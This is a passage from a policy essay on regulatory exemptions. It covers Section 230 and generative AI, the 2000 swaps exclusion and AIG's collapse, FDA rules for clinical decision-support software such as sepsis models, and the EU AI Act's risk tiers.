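*Bouck* was a decision about unproven allegations, and its plaintiffs lost in June for a different reason. Federal securities law bars many state-law claims over false statements that lead people to buy shares, and the plaintiffs' claims fell under that bar because they argued that Meta had helped make such statements. When a platform lacks immunity, a victim can argue the case, but another law may still bar the claim.

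Using AI does not by itself remove a platform's protection. As Crowell & Moring note, the same California district court ruled in 2024 that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. Cases that fall between moderating and writing are harder. If a search assistant quotes a defamatory web page word for word, the page's author provided the information. If it summarises the page and makes the accusation worse, the company has contributed something new. If it summarises the page accurately, a court could reasonably rule for or against protection.

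Cistulli worries in *Generative AI Meets Section 230* that excluding generative AI from Section 230 altogether would hurt small companies most, because they can least afford litigation. The article proposes duties that vary with a company's size and the risk of its system. Cost is a fair reason to limit a small company's duties, but a victim's injury is no less serious because a start-up caused it. Compulsory insurance, which Carson suggests as part of a federal framework, would deal with that problem better than immunity.

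Senators have proposed explicitly excluding generative AI from Section 230. Carson supports this even though he thinks the existing text is already clear. His reason is that in *Zeran*, a court under pressure to decide a new kind of case read the law more broadly than its words required, and other courts followed it for more than two decades. In a Nevada case, Meta has asked the Supreme Court to decide how subsection (c)(1) applies to claims about platform design (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). A broad ruling for Meta could also affect AI products, because AI companies could argue that a harmful answer selects and arranges what other people wrote.

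## Privately traded derivatives, 2000 to 2010

When Congress excluded most privately traded derivatives from regulation in 2000, it left more of the ordinary law in place than it had with Section 230, which took away lawsuits that victims could otherwise have brought. Parties to a derivative could still sue each other for fraud or breach of contract. This restraint instead failed because much of the harm in the 2008 financial crisis threatened people who had not signed the contracts.

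### How the contracts work

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. Some derivatives trade on regulated exchanges, where a clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller and covers the loss if either defaults. An over-the-counter derivative is a private agreement between two parties, who can tailor its terms but must each bear the risk that the other won't pay. *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (Born, 1998) gives the example of a company that has borrowed at a variable interest rate and fears that rates will rise. The company can agree to pay another firm a fixed rate and receive a variable one, which in effect gives it a fixed-rate loan.

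A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. Suppose a bank owns bonds with a face value of $50 million and pays a seller $5 million a year for protection. If the bonds default and are then worth $30 million, the seller pays the bank the $20 million difference. Even before any default, if the bonds' market price falls to $40 million, the contract may require the seller to give the bank $10 million in cash as collateral, which the bank returns if the price recovers. The buyer doesn't have to own the bonds, so ten buyers could hold a total of $500 million of protection on the same $50 million of debt.

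### Born's question

American law required futures contracts to trade on exchanges. In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforced that law, exempted individually negotiated swaps between institutions, companies and wealthy people. By mid-1997 the main types of contract had a notional value of $28.7 trillion, about two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. (Notional value is the amount used to calculate payments. The contracts' market value was only about 3% of it.)

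In May 1998 the CFTC, chaired by Brooksley Born, asked whether the exemption still made sense. Its *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) invited comments on capital, record-keeping, reporting, sales practices and clearing. The agency said it was open to loosening or tightening the rules, and that any new restrictions would apply only to future contracts. Born's case for a review was largely about customers. She told Congress that less experienced buyers had entered the market, and that government auditors had counted 360 losses among users, 58% of which reportedly involved concerns about how dealers had sold the contracts.

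Even asking the question alarmed the industry, because a court might decide that a swap was legally a future and fell outside the exemption. The contract would then be illegal, and the losing party might refuse to pay. On the day of the CFTC's announcement, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt expressed "grave concerns" in a statement from the Treasury's Office of Public Affairs (1998). Notes from an officials' meeting that April, quoted in POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, record a fear that the business would move to London. Later in 1998, Congress restricted the CFTC's power to make rules on swaps until March 1999.

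### The criteria for exclusion

Two congressional committee chairmen asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, to recommend a policy. Born had left the CFTC by the time the group reported. In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the group unanimously proposed excluding most financial swaps from the CFTC's governing law. Congress took the same general approach in December 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. The new act also overrode state gambling laws that might have made swaps unenforceable.

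The Working Group gave four main reasons, all of them sensible for harm between the two parties:

- **The parties were sophisticated.** A bank or large company can hire experts, demand collateral or refuse the deal, so it doesn't need the protections that a small investor does.
- **Regulators already supervised most dealers.** Most belonged to banks or securities firms, so an official was already checking, directly or indirectly, whether they could honour their contracts.
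- **The contracts were hard to manipulate.** Most paid out according to prices in very large markets, and two firms with an interest-rate swap can't move American interest rates. Traders had tried to corner the supply of certain metals, so the Working Group refused to extend the exclusion to commodities with finite supplies.
- **Other people did not rely on the prices.** Many commodity markets take their prices from futures exchanges, but swap prices had no comparable role. A badly priced swap therefore mostly hurt whoever had agreed to it.

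Earlier disputes suggest that lawsuits could at least partly deal with this kind of harm. Orange County in California lost $1.5 billion on derivatives in 1994 and went bankrupt. Merrill Lynch, which had sold them, later paid $400 million to settle claims that it had given the county deceptive information. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, uses the case to argue that supposedly sophisticated investors need protection too. That is a fair point, but the county knew whom to sue and the dealer could pay.

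### What the criteria left out

The Working Group considered the stability of the financial system. It wanted Congress to remove legal obstacles to clearinghouses for swaps and to make sure the clearinghouses were regulated, but it did not propose requiring anyone to use one. Otherwise it relied mainly on "private counterparty discipline", the care that firms take in choosing whom to trade with. A bank has good reason to check whether a seller will pay, but much less reason to consider how the seller's collapse would affect others.

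None of the four criteria took account of how many similar contracts one firm had sold. Suppose a seller with $5 million insures 100 bonds for $1 million each, and each bond has a 1% chance of becoming worthless. If the bonds fail independently, the chance that more than five fail, leaving the seller unable to pay, is about one in 2,000. If they all depend on the same house prices and fail together, the seller has a 1% chance of owing $100 million. The expected loss is $1 million in both cases, and each contract looks the same on its own.

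An authority could have spotted such a concentration only by adding up the contracts, and none had the information to do so. A buyer knew what it had bought from a seller, but not what others had bought from the same seller. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that a month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created.

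The market also changed after the Working Group classified it. At the end of 1998, interest-rate contracts made up 72% of the market and currency contracts 26%, and the Working Group's breakdown did not list credit derivatives. Credit default swaps grew to a notional value of roughly $58 trillion by the end of 2007. The exclusion covered them, and no one was required to check whether the original reasons for it still applied.

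### AIG

American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that by the end of 2007 it had sold credit default swaps with a notional value of $527 billion. About $379 billion of these mainly helped European banks meet capital rules, and AIG lost little on them. The trouble came from $78 billion of swaps on multi-sector collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of mortgages and other debts. AIG insured senior slices, whose holders are the last to lose money, and its managers believed these slices would not default. AIG would lose if house prices fell but would gain nothing extra if they rose.

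Selling a credit default swap is economically similar to borrowing money to buy the bond it insures. AIG's balance sheet showed about $11 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, but McDonald and Paulson put the figure at about $16 with the swaps included. The public could not have worked out the danger, because AIG's 2006 annual report gave the total value of its swaps but no details. AIG first publicly disclosed its swaps on mixed pools of debt in August 2007, about 20 months after it had reportedly decided to stop selling them.

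Many of the contracts let buyers demand more collateral if AIG's credit rating fell. Some contracts with the French bank Société Générale required no collateral until the insured securities had lost 8% of their value, but only while AIG kept a high rating. On Monday 15 September 2008, the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG. Société Générale's collateral demands rose to $9.8 billion, from $4.3 billion the previous Friday. The table shows the totals for all buyers of AIG's swaps on the mixed pools.

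| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 15 September | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 16 September | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

Each buyer's collateral clause was prudent and was the sort of self-protection the Working Group had relied on. But the clauses took effect together, which helped push AIG towards the failure each buyer was guarding against.

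On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. Total commitments later reached $182.3 billion, and the amount paid out peaked at $141.8 billion in April 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*. The government eventually received about $23.1 billion more than it had paid out. That figure covers only cash, so it doesn't reflect the full economic cost of the rescue, which includes the risk that taxpayers took.

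Nobody can say exactly what an AIG bankruptcy would have done. McDonald and Paulson calculate that the missing collateral was less than 10% of the capital of each of the six most exposed banks, so the direct losses would probably not have ruined them. But a bank that loses capital may sell assets to keep the same ratio of capital to assets. To do so after a $4.2 billion loss, Société Générale would have had to sell about $128 billion of assets. The six banks together would have had to sell $312 billion during a panic, which would have lowered the value of similar assets held by others.

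### Why lawsuits could not help

AIG's counterparties had valid contracts, but their demands for payment were helping to make AIG unable to pay court judgments. Others harmed by the crisis had no contract with AIG to enforce. If an employee lost a job because a company could no longer borrow, the loss was purely financial, and American courts often refuse to compensate such losses, as the StarLink farmers found. The employee also could not prove which of many failing institutions was responsible.

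The threat of lawsuits would not have deterred AIG much either. Its managers thought the insured securities were safe, so they would have expected to pay little in damages. A court would also have had no time to sort out the claims. Ben Bernanke, who had succeeded Greenspan at the Federal Reserve, said the United States had no legal system for safely winding down a large international financial conglomerate (PropertyCasualty360, 2009). An ordinary bankruptcy might eventually have compensated some creditors, but it could not have undone a panic.

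### The warnings before 2008

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates in economics, nearly collapsed in September 1998, four months after Born's question. It had borrowed heavily and held derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion. The New York Fed brought together the fund's main creditors, and 14 firms put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a sudden failure. These firms, some of the most sophisticated in the world, had badly underestimated the fund's total risk.

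This was good evidence against relying on counterparties, but the Working Group responded by proposing that regulators be able to get more information about one group of dealers, the unregulated affiliates of securities and futures firms. Greenspan declined to endorse even that, though in the 1999 report he deferred to the agencies responsible. The proposal did not cover dealers that belonged to insurers. The Working Group knew of a few, but considered their market share small and recommended only continued monitoring.

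Greenspan himself said in May 1998 that nobody would know "how vulnerable that whole structure is until we have it really tested". The near collapse of Long-Term Capital Management could have counted as a test, but private firms paid for the rescue and markets recovered, so it was easy to conclude that the system had coped. The senator who helped request the Working Group's study later told a U.S. Senate hearing that the request followed both the fund's near collapse and the CFTC's question, and was meant to bring certainty to the market. The lack of legal certainty was a real problem, but solving it did not address hidden concentrations of risk.

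The Working Group said regulation might be justified later if other markets came to rely on prices from electronic swap-trading systems. It set no comparable threshold for one seller's total exposure or for the growth of a new type of contract. Born might have proposed withdrawing an exemption, but after 2000 the CFTC could not do so because the exclusion was now in a statute. By the time AIG's first large losses appeared in 2007, the dangerous contracts already existed, and a new rule on selling them would have come too late.

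### The Dodd-Frank Act

In July 2010 Congress reversed most of the exclusion through the Dodd-Frank Act. While the bill was still before Congress, CFTC chairman Gary Gensler described it as the first comprehensive regulation of this market in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Gensler, 2010).

The act requires swap dealers to register and hold capital. If regulators decide that a standardised type of swap is suitable for clearing, the parties must generally use a clearinghouse and trade on an exchange or similar platform. The clearinghouse becomes the counterparty to both sides. It takes collateral at the start and collects losses daily, so a seller like AIG can't run up billions of dollars in unmet demands for collateral. Financial firms must also exchange collateral on many private swaps, while ordinary companies that use swaps to reduce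 their own business risks can opt out of clearing.

Parties must report their swaps to databases that regulators can inspect, which directly addresses the lack of information. Clearing concentrates risk in the clearinghouse, as the Working Group had already pointed out, so the clearinghouse itself needs careful supervision. The act also created a council that can place large nonbank financial companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The council did this to AIG in 2013 and reversed the decision in 2017.

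### How much of the crisis did derivatives cause?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority called the 2000 legislation "a key turning point" toward the crisis. It argued that credit default swaps encouraged investors to buy risky mortgage securities and let them place many bets on the same mortgages, which multiplied the losses. When house prices fell, AIG couldn't meet its obligations, and uncertainty about millions of other contracts worsened the panic. The commission also concluded that AIG would have had to hold adequate reserves if the law had treated its swaps as insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011).

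Four of the ten commissioners disagreed with the majority. Born was one of the six in the majority (Hennessey, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission op-ed*), so she was helping to judge a policy she had fought. One dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed mainly government housing policy. He said the commission had found no evidence that credit default swaps contributed significantly to the crisis through connections between firms, and that AIG was an outlier (ThinkAdvisor, 2011). But the government rescued AIG before its failure could spread, so the absence of a chain of failures is weak evidence that AIG's collapse would not have caused one.

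The other three dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, took a middle position in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. They accepted that officials had good reason to fear that AIG's failure would spread, but argued that derivatives unrelated to credit played no meaningful part and that many firms failed separately because they had all bet on housing. Large banks also failed in European countries with stricter rules. Holtz-Eakin later told the House Financial Services Committee that only a handful of derivatives were involved and that Dodd-Frank did not closely match the causes of the crisis.

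Research on AIG also gives derivatives a smaller role than the popular account does. The legal scholar Hester Peirce emphasises that the company was exposed to mortgage securities in several ways. AIG's life insurers had lent out their bonds for cash, and AIG had invested much of it in mortgage-related assets. McDonald and Paulson find that this lending business lost at least $21 billion, similar to the losses on the swaps. Without the rescue, eight of the group's 11 largest life insurers would have ended 2008 with negative capital.

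The dissenters are probably right that swaps did not cause the crisis by themselves, and about interest-rate swaps in particular, so the 2000 exclusion looks too broad rather than entirely wrong. The case for regulating credit default swaps in advance doesn't require that they were the main cause, because even a contributing cause can do harm that lawsuits can't repair. But a new rule for swaps would not have been enough to make AIG safe. State regulators already supervised its life insurers, and a federal agency oversaw the parent company and was responsible for the subsidiary that sold the swaps.

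## Medical software that the US regulator chose not to review

In 2016 Congress took five kinds of medical software out of the FDA's control, but it was more careful than it had been with swaps. It let the FDA bring three of them back under review and required a report every two years on the safety of all five. Both provisions depend on evidence of harm, which is hard to get for software whose makers have no duty to report injuries.

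### Device classes and enforcement discretion

American law sorts medical devices into three classes according to the controls they need, as the Federal Register (2011) summarises. Class I devices, such as bandages, need only general controls, which include registration, adverse-event reporting and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, also need special controls, for example performance standards. Most class II devices need FDA clearance before sale, but the maker usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, for which the maker must present evidence of safety and effectiveness.

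Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on its intended use, so a program meant to diagnose or treat a disease can be one even if it runs on an ordinary phone.

Enforcement discretion means that the FDA chooses not to enforce some or all of these requirements against a product that is still legally a device. The agency can reverse that decision later without asking Congress. The FDA has no such choice when a product falls outside the legal definition of a device. It also loses some of its tools for responding to harm, because the duty to report injuries and the power to order a recall apply only to devices.

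Patients can still sue over excluded software, and its makers lack one defense that makers of approved class III devices have. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal premarket approval blocks many state-law claims over the safety of such devices, but excluded software never goes through that approval.

### From a policy on apps to a statute

In September 2013 the FDA published a policy on mobile medical apps. The agency planned to regulate apps that turned a phone into a medical device, such as one that recorded the heart's electrical activity. It did not intend to enforce its device requirements for lower-risk apps, such as those that reminded patients to take their medicine. Other apps, such as electronic textbooks, were not medical devices.

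Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions*, a law firm's summary, describes how the FDA extended this restraint. In 2015 the agency reissued its policy on apps and announced enforcement discretion for software that stores or transfers data from medical devices. In 2016 it issued guidance on general wellness products. Meanwhile, members of Congress had introduced bills to limit the FDA's power by law, which would give developers more certainty than a policy the agency could withdraw.

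In December 2016, Section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act excluded from FDA regulation software for hospital administration, healthy lifestyles, electronic patient records, the transfer and display of test results, and some kinds of clinical decision support. According to a lawyer quoted in FDAnews' *Software Exclusions, Breakthrough Devices Featured in 21st Century Cures Act*, the exclusions for lifestyle and patient-record software were uncontroversial because the FDA had already said it would not regulate them. For those products, Congress made permanent a policy the FDA had already tried.

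### The four conditions for decision support

Decision-support software gives a clinician information or advice about a patient, from a vaccination reminder to a ranked list of cancer treatments. Under the statute, published by govinfo, it escapes review only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system. A program that reads X-rays is therefore still a device.
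- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

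The condition about independent review matters most because it relies on the clinician to do the checking that the regulator would otherwise do. A doctor who can see why a program recommends a drug, and has time to check the reason, should catch many of the program's errors before they affect the patient. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that developers explain the program's general method in plain language, describe the data behind it and report how well the program performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the program point out missing or unexpected patient data. Proprietary software can qualify if it provides enough of this information.

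A rule-based drug alert and an opaque sepsis model show how the conditions work. The alert warns that two prescribed drugs interact dangerously and cites the official drug label. The model combines dozens of items from a patient's record into a score and sounds an alarm when the score is high. (Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors try to treat it within hours.)

| Condition | Drug alert | Opaque sepsis model |
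|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met: uses prescriptions and allergies | Met only if it avoids continuous or closely repeated readings |
| Uses medical information | Met | Met if it uses only ordinary records and test results |
| Supports a professional's decision | Met: warns the prescriber | Not met, in the FDA's view: gives a specific diagnostic output |
| Allows independent review | Met: the prescriber can check the source | Not met: hidden reasoning and too little time |

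The statute does not mention alarms or time pressure. The FDA reasons that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions (automation bias) and that urgency makes this worse. This seems a fair reading of the condition about independent review, because review takes time. Under the FDA's reading, a sepsis alarm would remain a device even if it came with a perfect explanation.

### The 2022 guidance and the 2026 revision

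An earlier draft of the FDA's guidance was more flexible. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, it proposed enforcement discretion for some software that did not meet the statutory conditions, if the software only informed care for medical conditions that were not serious. The final guidance of September 2022 dropped this approach. It interpreted the statute to mean that software must offer a clinician options, not a single answer, and it treated a risk score for a specific disease as a diagnostic answer. It listed tools for predicting sepsis, the deterioration of hospital patients and opioid addiction among the devices. Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke* notes that the regulatory status of some predictive tools had previously been unclear.

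Critics, including Bill Cassidy, who now chairs the Senate health committee, objected that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports their view that the policy held back innovation. They had a good point about single answers, because the statute's test is whether a doctor can check a recommendation, and one well-explained recommendation may be easier to check than a list of ten.

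The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The agency still classifies software that gives a single answer as a device, but it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test therefore does not need FDA review. The FDA still expects to regulate a program that predicts whether a patient will have a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

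The revision also moved time pressure from the condition about supporting a professional to the condition about independent review. This matters because the new enforcement discretion covers only software that fails the first condition but meets the second. An urgent sepsis alarm fails both, so it remains under FDA oversight.

Commentators disagree about how much changed. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026) argues that the guidance meaningfully expands what sophisticated software can do without oversight, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. The change is large for risk calculators and small for emergency alarms. Developers also have a lot of discretion over what counts as "clinically appropriate". One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic, although doctors can often choose among several reasonable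 ones.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA made these changes without first asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. A future FDA could withdraw them almost as easily. In August 2026, the American Hospital Association asked the agency to make the flexibility for single recommendations permanent. That would give hospitals certainty but make it harder for the FDA to respond if such tools turned out to be dangerous.

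Developers also decide for themselves whether their software is a device, much as plant developers did under the SECURE rule. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) describes companies with nearly identical products that reach different conclusions. It adds that a product can start outside the definition and become a device after an update that lets it predict risk or suggest a diagnosis. An exempt developer does not have to notify the FDA, so the agency may not know that the product has become a device.

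### The power to bring software back

The FDA can regulate an excluded product again if it finds that using the software "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". This power covers software for patient records, the transfer and display of test results, and decision support, but not administrative or lifestyle software.

In making the finding, the FDA must consider four factors:

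- how likely and how severe the harm to patients would be if the software did not work as intended;
- how far the software is meant to support a professional's judgment;
- whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the information or recommendation;
- who will use the software, and where.

The agency must then publish a proposed order in the Federal Register, with its reasons and evidence, and allow at least 30 days for comment before it issues a final order. This is much quicker than passing a law. The standard covers future harm, so the FDA need not wait for a patient to die. Congress also left the FDA free to regulate any software risky enough to meet the criteria for class III.

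The FDA does not appear to have ever used its power to bring excluded software back under regulation. A proposed order would be public, and the 2026 guidance describes the power without mentioning one. One likely reason is that the FDA found an easier route. In 2022 it declared that sepsis alarms had never met the conditions for exclusion, so it did not have to publish a finding of danger or the evidence for one. This was quicker, but it shifted the debate from the risk of the software to the meaning of the statute.

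### Evidence on unreviewed tools

The FDA's fourth safety report, the *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), found more benefits than risks. Most of the decision support studies it reviewed tested reminders and standard sets of orders. For instance, alerts about unnecessary tests for a bowel infection reduced orders by 27.3% at a group of 11 hospitals. The FDA included studies regardless of their quality, and many measured what doctors ordered rather than whether patients recovered. This is decent evidence that simple tools can be useful, but we can learn little from it about opaque predictive models.

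The report describes only three adverse-event reports about decision support, none of which involved direct harm to a patient. In one, a program failed to warn about some drug allergies because the underlying codes were wrong. The FDA acknowledges that such events may be underrepresented, since nobody has to report them for excluded software. The agency also does not verify the reports it receives, and these reports cannot show what caused an injury or how often a problem occurs.

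Adverse-event reports can still reveal a visible malfunction. One report described a data system that showed the wrong patient's name in a medical record, which led to a misdiagnosis and an improper operation. But such reports are badly suited to detecting a model that is less accurate than its maker believes. If a sepsis alarm fails to sound and the patient dies, the death looks like any other death from sepsis, and staff have no reason to blame the software. This also weakens liability, because the family may never learn that the software mattered and would struggle to prove that an alarm would have saved the patient.

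Researchers can find such failures by comparing a model's predictions with the records of thousands of patients. The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted without FDA review. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert threshold they examined, it flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of those in which the patient had sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

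Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%. The company objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it, and it later released a revised version to be trained on each hospital's own data. That answer is technically reasonable, but it also means that one national test would not show how well the product works in a particular hospital.

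A later Michigan study suggests why the original model could look better than it was. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that it ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and an alarm is much less useful by then.

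Even a weak predictor can help in the right setting. In a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed the Epic model's warnings to doctors and pharmacists for some of the patients. Those patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Aaron Boussina and colleagues (2024) found that deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after the University of California San Diego introduced a different model, although other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the fall. The case against unreviewed sepsis models is therefore that hospitals could not tell good ones from bad ones. The FDA can review such tools, as it did when it authorised an AI sepsis test from the company Prenosis in April 2024.

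Transparent tools also fail. David Classen and colleagues (2020) tested hospitals' prescribing systems with simulated orders that could seriously harm a patient. The systems caught about 54% of the problems in 2009 and 66% in 2018. Prescribers can check only the warnings that appear, so the condition about independent review protects patients from bad advice much better than from missing advice.

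It may not protect them well from bad advice either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients described in written cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also showed which parts of an X-ray had influenced its advice, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. Software that analyzes images counts as a medical device anyway, and a written reason might be easier to check than a highlighted X-ray. But the result is a reason not to assume that doctors will notice a model's mistakes when its advice comes with an explanation.

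### Generative AI that gives health advice

A large language model can both summarise a guideline for a doctor and name a diagnosis, so it is hard to classify as software that the FDA reviews or software that it does not. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an FDA public meeting held that March, an official said that software built on such a model may meet the condition about independent review if it sufficiently enables a professional to check the basis of its recommendations.

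Developers can make a good case for this approach, since a chatbot that links each claim to a published study may be easier to check than an older risk formula, and reviewing every update could leave doctors with outdated versions. In January 2026, FDA commissioner Martin Makary presented the revised guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026) reports that Makary also promised a new regulatory framework for AI.

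Critics reply that a language model's explanation may be persuasive without describing how the model reached its answer. DocNotes agrees that doctors should understand a recommendation, but warns that the quality of explanations will vary. Links to sources partly solve this problem, because a doctor can read the source however the model reached its answer. They don't help when the model leaves out a relevant study or the doctor is too busy to open them.

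The American Hospital Association (AHA) supports the looser rules on decision support, but it warns that AI-enabled devices can be biased, invent information or become less accurate over time. It wants standards for checking AI vendors' products after hospitals start using them, with stricter checks for riskier tools. Such checks could catch the kind of failure that Wong and colleagues found, and they would suit frequently changing software better than a single review before sale.

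Keeping a general model within the exclusion is also hard. Gary Weissman and colleagues (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, found that two popular models readily gave the kind of advice that would make a program a medical device, including in emergencies. A developer can instruct a model to give only supporting information, but the instruction may fail when a user describes a patient having a heart attack.

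Advice to the public raises a different problem, because the exclusion for decision support covers only software for professionals. The FDA regards software that gives patients recommendations about a disease as a device, though it does not enforce the rules against some low-risk products. A general chatbot can nevertheless avoid this status if its maker does not intend it for medical use. OpenAI, for example, describes the health feature it added to ChatGPT in January 2026 as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Intended use is a workable test for a product with one purpose, but it is a poor guide to the risk of a chatbot that people consult about their symptoms whatever the disclaimer says. (Chatbots that people use for emotional support have led to separate lawsuits and laws.)

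Testing a model without users can also misrepresent the risk to the public. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description. People who used the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a web search. Users often left out important details or did not pick the right answer from the model's suggestions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

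The FDA's rules for wellness products create the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A wearable device may now suggest that its user see a doctor and still count as a wellness product, but only if it does not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or state a clinical threshold. The limits that keep the product outside regulation also remove the information that would make its advice useful, and the AHA asks how a patient or doctor is supposed to use such a warning.

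## What AI law now leaves unregulated in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act treats AI in general much as Congress treated medical software in 2016. In both cases, lawmakers decided which uses were dangerous enough to regulate in advance, left most others alone, and gave an agency the power to change the list. The main American proposal of 2025 would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years, regardless of how dangerous the AI was. Both approaches leave a great deal to remedies after harm occurs, so their safety depends partly on what injured people can claim.

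### The AI Act's tiers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, has four tiers of risk (European Commission, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026).

| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Some social scoring; reading emotions at work or school | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| High risk | Screening job applicants; scoring people's credit | Risk management, testing, documentation and human oversight |
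| Transparency risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Disclosure that people are dealing with AI or AI-made material |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters; most business software | Almost none specific to AI |

(General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, also have separate rules that depend on their capabilities.)

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an independent safety check, such as a lift, or because it is such a product itself. Any other system can be high-risk only if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes this list as exhaustive, so an unlisted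 use in one of those areas is not high-risk under Annex III, however worrying it looks. Even high-risk systems rarely need a regulator's approval. The provider, meaning the company that develops an Annex III system or sells it under its own name, can usually assess its own compliance.

The lowest tier is by far the largest. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it expected the high-risk rules to cover 5% to 15% of AI applications. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not classify the other 40%. Although the law was still a draft, this uncertainty is more troubling than the size of the lowest tier, because a company that can't tell which tier its system is in may spend money on rules that don't apply or ignore rules that do.

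European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) charts the risk tiers and labels the lowest one "not regulated". That is true only of rules written for AI, because data protection, consumer and discrimination law still apply to systems in that tier.

The act also limits what national governments can add. According to its first recital, it aims to prevent member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI unless the act allows it, though Article 2 exempts laws that favour workers. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the draft might stop member states from regulating even AI that the act barely regulated. If they are right, Europe also has a form of preemption, in which central law displaces local law.

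### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter.
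- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result. For instance, it might check whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents.

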